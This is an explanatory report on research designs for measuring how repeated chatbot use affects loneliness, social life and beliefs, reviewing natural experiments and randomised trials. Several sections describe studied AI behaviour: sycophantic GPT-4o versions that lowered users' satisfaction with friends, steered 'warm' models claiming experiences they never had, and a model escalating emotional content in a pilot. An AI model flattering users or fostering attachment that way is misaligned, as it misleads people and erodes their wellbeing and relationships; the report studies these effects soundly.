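Suppose GPT-4o's users are lonelier two weeks after losing access because they miss it, but after six months they are less lonely than the comparison group's trend would predict. This might happen if the model had been replacing human company. A study that ended after two weeks would miss the improvement. To interpret the six-month result, investigators would need to know who had moved to another companion and assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That assumption is doubtful, because people still using GPT-4o in January 2026 had chosen to keep it after GPT-5 arrived. A trial can avoid the assumption by removing access at random, as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026)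 did with 625 ChatGPT users, but only for as long as participants will accept.

Launches are harder to interpret than losses because people adopt new features gradually. Dai and colleagues followed 137,154 posts over three years and found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, started becoming more common around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Their proposed monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update drew public attention.

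Dai and colleagues allowed the trend to change only on the dates of 12 major releases. OpenAI had also introduced memory in April 2024, so an increase caused by memory could look like an effect of GPT-4o. They therefore don't claim to have shown causation. The extension of memory in April 2025 isn't a clean comparison either, because it coincided with the sycophantic update. Comparing people who switch memory on with people who leave it off brings back self-selection. A provider could avoid both problems by introducing memory in different countries on different dates and changing nothing else at the same time.

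Outages usually last hours, which is too short for a slow harm to develop or fade. They could still reveal dependence if logs showed some users trying to reconnect every few minutes through the night. Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the output of software developers in Italy immediately fell by 8.7% relative to developers elsewhere. The true effect of losing access was probably larger, because some developers got around the block. If 40% of developers did, the fall among the rest would have been 14.5%. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also found a drop in output, but it was brief because users soon found other ways to reach ChatGPT.

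A fall in output could simply mean that ChatGPT had been useful, even if the developers were as skilled as ever. To detect a loss of skill, investigators would have to compare the developers' unaided work during the block with their unaided work before they first used ChatGPT.

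## Randomised trials of repeated use

In a randomised trial, researchers make a change themselves and randomly assign who gets it. They don't have to wait for a company or government to change something, as they would for a natural experiment.

Random assignment deals with confounding even when nobody has measured the confounder. In the earlier invented example of 2,000 chatbot users, 600 of the 800 lonely people chose heavy use, so heavy users had 1.75 times the rate of depression although the chatbot caused none of the depression. If a computer instead picks 1,000 of the 2,000 at random for heavy use, about 400 of those will be lonely, and the number will rarely differ from 400 by more than about 20. About 110 people in each group become depressed, so the false association disappears. Random assignment also balances family history, bad jobs and any other differences between people that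 existed before the trial.

Randomisation isolates only the effect of what the researchers assign. If they assign a tone of voice, the trial measures the effect of that tone, not the effect of using a chatbot or of using it for longer.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial alongside OpenAI's analysis of conversation logs. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT in one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and had one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

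Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. With about 327 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, or a smaller one after adjusting for people's first answers. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The second finding is observational, because the trial did not assign how much time participants spent using ChatGPT. For example, a participant who lost a job in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also ended the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for later events. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, was wary of people concluding that more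 use necessarily causes harm. Testing whether it does would require a trial that randomly assigns people to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave more weight to differences between the conditions. It reported that voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions and emphasises the association with chosen use. It is more cautious about comparing heavy users of voice with heavy users of text, since people in both groups chose to use it heavily and voice may attract different heavy users than text does.

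Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the start. But they all used ChatGPT, so they might have improved just as much without it. They also used it for only about five minutes a day on average. Even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day, whereas the 13-year-old in Aquilina's case report talked to a chatbot for five hours a night.

### Chatbots compared with something else

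In a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Compared with the others, the chatbot group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. The chatbot group nevertheless rated their conversations as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out.

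This is the strongest randomised evidence so far that personal use of chatbots can make people lonelier. The average effect may still be small, because a trial this large can detect very slight changes. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), gives a target of 8,000 people finishing, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. One person would hardly notice a change of that size. But if 10% of a population were above a threshold for severe loneliness and everyone's score rose by 0.06 standard deviations, about 11.1% would be above it, or 1.1 million more people among 100 million users.

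Participants also don't always do what a trial asks. Some people in the chatbot group will skip days, and some in the other group will have personal conversations with a chatbot anyway, so the measured difference will be smaller than the effect of the conversations themselves. Suppose the request raises the share of people who regularly have such conversations from 20% to 70%, and the groups' average loneliness ends up differing by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on the people who changed their behaviour because of the request is then 0.05/(0.70 − 0.20) = 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the request affects loneliness only through the conversations, which may not be true, since a daily instruction to discuss personal matters with a machine could remind people that they have nobody else to tell.

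A trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from the effect of doing a daily task by giving the comparison group a similar task. The University of British Columbia's (UBC's) *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes such a trial at the university. The trial randomly assigned 296 first-term students to chat with "Sam", a supportive chatbot, text another new student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely, according to UBC Psychology. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which takes far less time.

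In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano also used an active comparison. They assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. But if the groups were about equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, nearly seven times the difference the French team planned for. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers didn't assign how human the chatbot seemed, so here too the link may not be causal. People who tend to see a chatbot as human may also be more likely to report that it affected them.

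*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one of the longest trials, in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo studied 120 severely lonely college students in China. Half followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included sharing their feelings with it and completing its psychological assessments. The others had access to counselling and attended mental health events, and their teachers were encouraged to pay attention to their needs. The Replika group was less lonely than the comparison group after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious.

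The students probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work, and they rated their own loneliness. The Replika group also had a structured programme, while much of the other group's support was optional. A trial that gave both groups the same programme, but with a human volunteer or a diary in place of Replika for one of them, would separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the routine. The outcomes that Hedrih describes also don't show whether the students had come to depend on Replika, which could itself be why they felt less lonely.

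### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Other trials give everyone a chatbot and vary its behaviour, which is closer to the decisions developers make. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector at full strength made the model warm and chatty, to the point of claiming experiences it had never had, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Because the strength can take any value in between, the researchers could test it like the dose of a drug.

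The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or government policy, and varied whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations.

In the first session, participants rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that tested only single conversations would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the warmer versions a month later. People who used the warmer versions also became more attached to them. They were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. The effects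 were largest when relationship-seeking was at half strength, and full strength put some people off.

Much of the increase in sadness over the month came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so part of the increase may have been an ordinary reaction to an ending rather than steadily growing attachment.

The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

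Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early sign of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. Random variation could produce that figure, because about 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who used a warm version for emotional conversations instead of a cold one for policy conversations, one more showed it. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of emotional dependence, because it doesn't require distress or the loss of other relationships.

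In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy instead. In their three-week trial, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no AI. The topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where automatic agreement could do harm.

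People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before. They became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

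The drop in satisfaction might be an early stage of slow harm, since people who enjoy their friends less may eventually see them less. Three weeks was too short to find out whether they do. Ibrahim and colleagues had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating. The people without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so their answers are little help in judging week-to-week changes. The neutral chatbot may have made people more satisfied with their friends, while the sycophantic one had no effect.

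In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, and they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality would therefore probably not prevent this kind of harm.

Personalisation has had weaker effects than either warmth or sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another to the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third to neither. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation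 did change how they sought advice and shared information. Memory also made little difference to most outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

These results are weak evidence that memory is safe. On the fifth day, the model in the DeepMind study could draw on at most four earlier conversations, whereas a commercial assistant may have a year of them. The study also did not randomise repeated use. Every participant used a model on all five days, so there is no comparison group for the changes over time.

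### Whether beliefs change and stay changed

Few trials have followed beliefs over several weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data from 770 Italian adults who had one conversation a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models and gave them one topic for all four conversations: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view.

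The design can show whether one model is more persuasive than another and whether reported changes get bigger or smaller from week to week. But because everyone used a chatbot, it can't show how much people's opinions would have changed without one. The conversations were also unlike ordinary use, because the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never let the user change the subject. An agreeable chatbot that might strengthen someone's existing belief would do nearly the opposite.

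The study also doesn't show whether the changes lasted, because participants gave their opinions only after each conversation, the last time immediately after the fourth. To measure fading, researchers would have to ask the same question before each conversation as well. If someone's belief rises from 50 to 54 points during a conversation and is back at 51 a week later, three quarters of the shift has faded. Repeating these measurements each week would show whether small shifts are likely to build up over a year or level off. A survey some months after the final conversation would show how much of the change remained.

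Kirk and colleagues found that after a month with a warmer model, participants were about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI systems are conscious than participants who had used a colder one. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one session with a model, and its warmth made no significant difference to this belief.

A test of one conversation might miss this apparent belief drift, but the comparison is uncertain because the two trials measured the belief at different times. People in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while people in the other trial answered about a month after their only session. That single session may also have shifted their belief, and the shift may have faded before they were asked. Asking people in the month-long trial again a month later would have helped settle this.

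### Why the results differ

Across the trials, people often enjoyed these conversations, but their enjoyment poorly predicted the effects over weeks. The trials had conflicting results on loneliness.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Lonelier, with less time in company |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the model | No detectable difference |
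| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | A neutral version | Less satisfied, same time with others |
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | Other modes and topics | No significant difference |
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | A journal, or texting a student | Same as the journal, worse than texting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Lu and Guo | 120 | 5 months | Counselling and other support | Less lonely |

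Much of the disagreement comes from the trials' different comparison groups. If every chatbot makes people slightly lonelier by taking up their evenings, a trial that compares two chatbots will find no difference, while one that compares a chatbot with ordinary life will find harm. The French result is therefore compatible with the null results of the MIT and Kirk trials.

Kirk and colleagues made one comparison similar to the French one. People who discussed emotional matters with the model for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had only one session with it. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07, so a very slight worsening is possible. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this evidence is weaker than their other results.

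In the Kirk trial, the warmer versions put people in a better mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not carry over to their emotional health. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as human interaction did, which seems to contradict the Canadian trial. Both could be right if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without making the next week any less lonely. The chatbots also differed, as the one in the experiments Sasin describes closely imitated a person, with pauses and a typing indicator.

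Unlike the other participants, the students in China were severely lonely. People with little company spend little time with friends that a chatbot could replace, and they may have more to gain from practising conversation. The French participants came from the general population, and most had a social life that a chatbot could partly replace. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the Chinese trial also differed in its product, length and comparison group. A large trial could test it by recruiting both lonely and sociable people and randomly assigning each person to the same chatbot or to no chatbot.

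### Rare harms in small trials

None of these trials is large enough to rule out severe but rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of 981 people has a psychotic episode, the true rate over those four weeks could still be as high as 3/981, or about 0.3%. Among a billion users, that would be 3 million people. If the true rate were 0.07%, a trial of this size would have about a 50% chance of including no cases.

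The Kirk trial gave participants a button for reporting harm, and they used it only for technical problems. With no reports of harm among the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, the upper bound on the rate of harm that people would report this way is about 0.15%. People would not use the button to report belief drift, and someone who had become attached to the model would have had little reason to press it.

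A larger trial lowers the upper bound on an event's rate only if the researchers measure that event. The French trial had about 6,200 people in its chatbot group, enough to bound a rate at roughly 1 in 2,000, but its surveys covered mood and loneliness, not hospital admissions. The researchers also never saw the conversations. This protected participants' privacy and let them talk naturally, but it meant nobody could spot a participant in trouble or check who had followed the instructions.

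### People who leave

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. In the earlier invented example, 10% of a companion app's new users became isolated, but only 4.7% of those who stayed were isolated. If 5% of a comparison group became isolated and nobody in it dropped out, a trial that surveyed only the people who stayed would make the app look slightly protective.

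In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out, with no significant difference between conditions. This is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. In the Kirk trial, 91% of those who started stayed to the end. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered for the Italian study remained, so its results may reflect unusually patient participants.

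How researchers pay participants affects who stays in a trial. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared people asked to use a chatbot for emotional purposes over five weeks with people who carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, although one suggested activity was trying to befriend the chatbot. The team paid the full hourly rate for each part of the study, whether or not people finished, and about 25% dropped out. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all the sessions. A completion bonus gives cleaner data, but in a trial of possible harm it also pays people to continue something that may be upsetting them. Researchers could avoid this by paying the bonus for answering the final survey, even if the participant has stopped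 using the chatbot.

### Assigning people to a suspected harm

Researchers can ethically test milder versions of behaviour that people already encounter in commercial products, with consent, monitoring and the option to withdraw, but they can't give people a chatbot to see whether it makes them psychotic. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on their scale of relationship-seeking and found that the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so several of their experimental versions were less relationship-seeking than what participants would have encountered elsewhere. Their trial also included weekly debriefs and ended with advice about relationships with AI.

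Such precautions tend to make a trial underestimate the harm. In a two-day pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations. Before the main study, they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. That was right for the participants, but it means the study can't show what happens to people whose chatbot escalates for months. Excluding people with a history of psychosis also limits a trial, because they may be at the highest risk.

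Researchers could instead randomly assign people to less exposure to a suspected cause of harm. For example, they could offer half of a group of heavy companion-app users a version that encourages breaks or disagrees more often. If those users become less isolated than the other half, the ordinary version was probably contributing to their isolation. Nobody would have to start using something risky for the trial, but the result would apply only to people willing to try the change.

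The results of a long trial may also describe a product that no longer exists. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. The Replika that the Chinese students used ran on GPT-3. A two-year trial started today would produce results about a model several generations old.

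Trials of a behaviour stay relevant longer than trials of a product. If sycophancy lowers people's satisfaction with their friends, that finding remains relevant to any later model that is equally sycophantic, and developers can measure a model's sycophancy in a day. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues built a scale on which they can place a new model without running another four-week trial. A more capable model might still affect people differently at the same level of warmth, so the result would need occasional checking.

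### Trials inside products

Providers could run much longer and larger trials on their own users. Companies already use A/B tests to compare versions of a product, but OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured mainly whether people liked and used it. In a *holdback* trial, the company launches a feature for nearly everyone but withholds it from a randomly chosen group for several months. If the feature is memory, both groups will use the same model, see the same news coverage and include a similar share of lonely people, so they will differ only in memory and its effects.

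The company would then compare well-being as well as engagement. Suppose memory raises the time people spend with the assistant by 8% and also raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. If the company measured only time, it would count memory as a success. To detect the change in loneliness, it would need about 1,570 completed questionnaires from each group. If one person in ten replied, inviting 16,000 people from each group would be enough.

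The survey would have to invite people who had stopped using the assistant too, since they may have left because of the memory feature. The low response rate would also matter if memory affected who replied, for example by making attached users more willing to respond. Comparing the two groups' response rates and earlier usage would reveal some of these differences.

For outcomes that a classifier can label, the company doesn't need a questionnaire, but it needs many more people. Detecting a rise in signs of emotional attachment from 0.15% to 0.18% of users would take about 287,000 people per group. No university could run a trial that large, but both groups together would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

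Withholding a new feature is easier to justify than assigning people to a suspected harm, because it exposes nobody to a risk that other users don't already face. Users should still know that the company runs such trials and be able to decline the questionnaires. A trial of memory can't use a convincing placebo, because people soon notice whether an assistant remembers them, and those who expect to benefit may report that they do.

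OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each taken part in published trials of repeated use. Those trials recruited volunteers for between five days and five weeks. None withheld a feature from ordinary users for months and reported the effect on their well-being. A provider running such a trial could publicly register the outcomes it planned to measure, as most of the research teams here did. That would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, such as a finding that its most popular feature made people lonelier.
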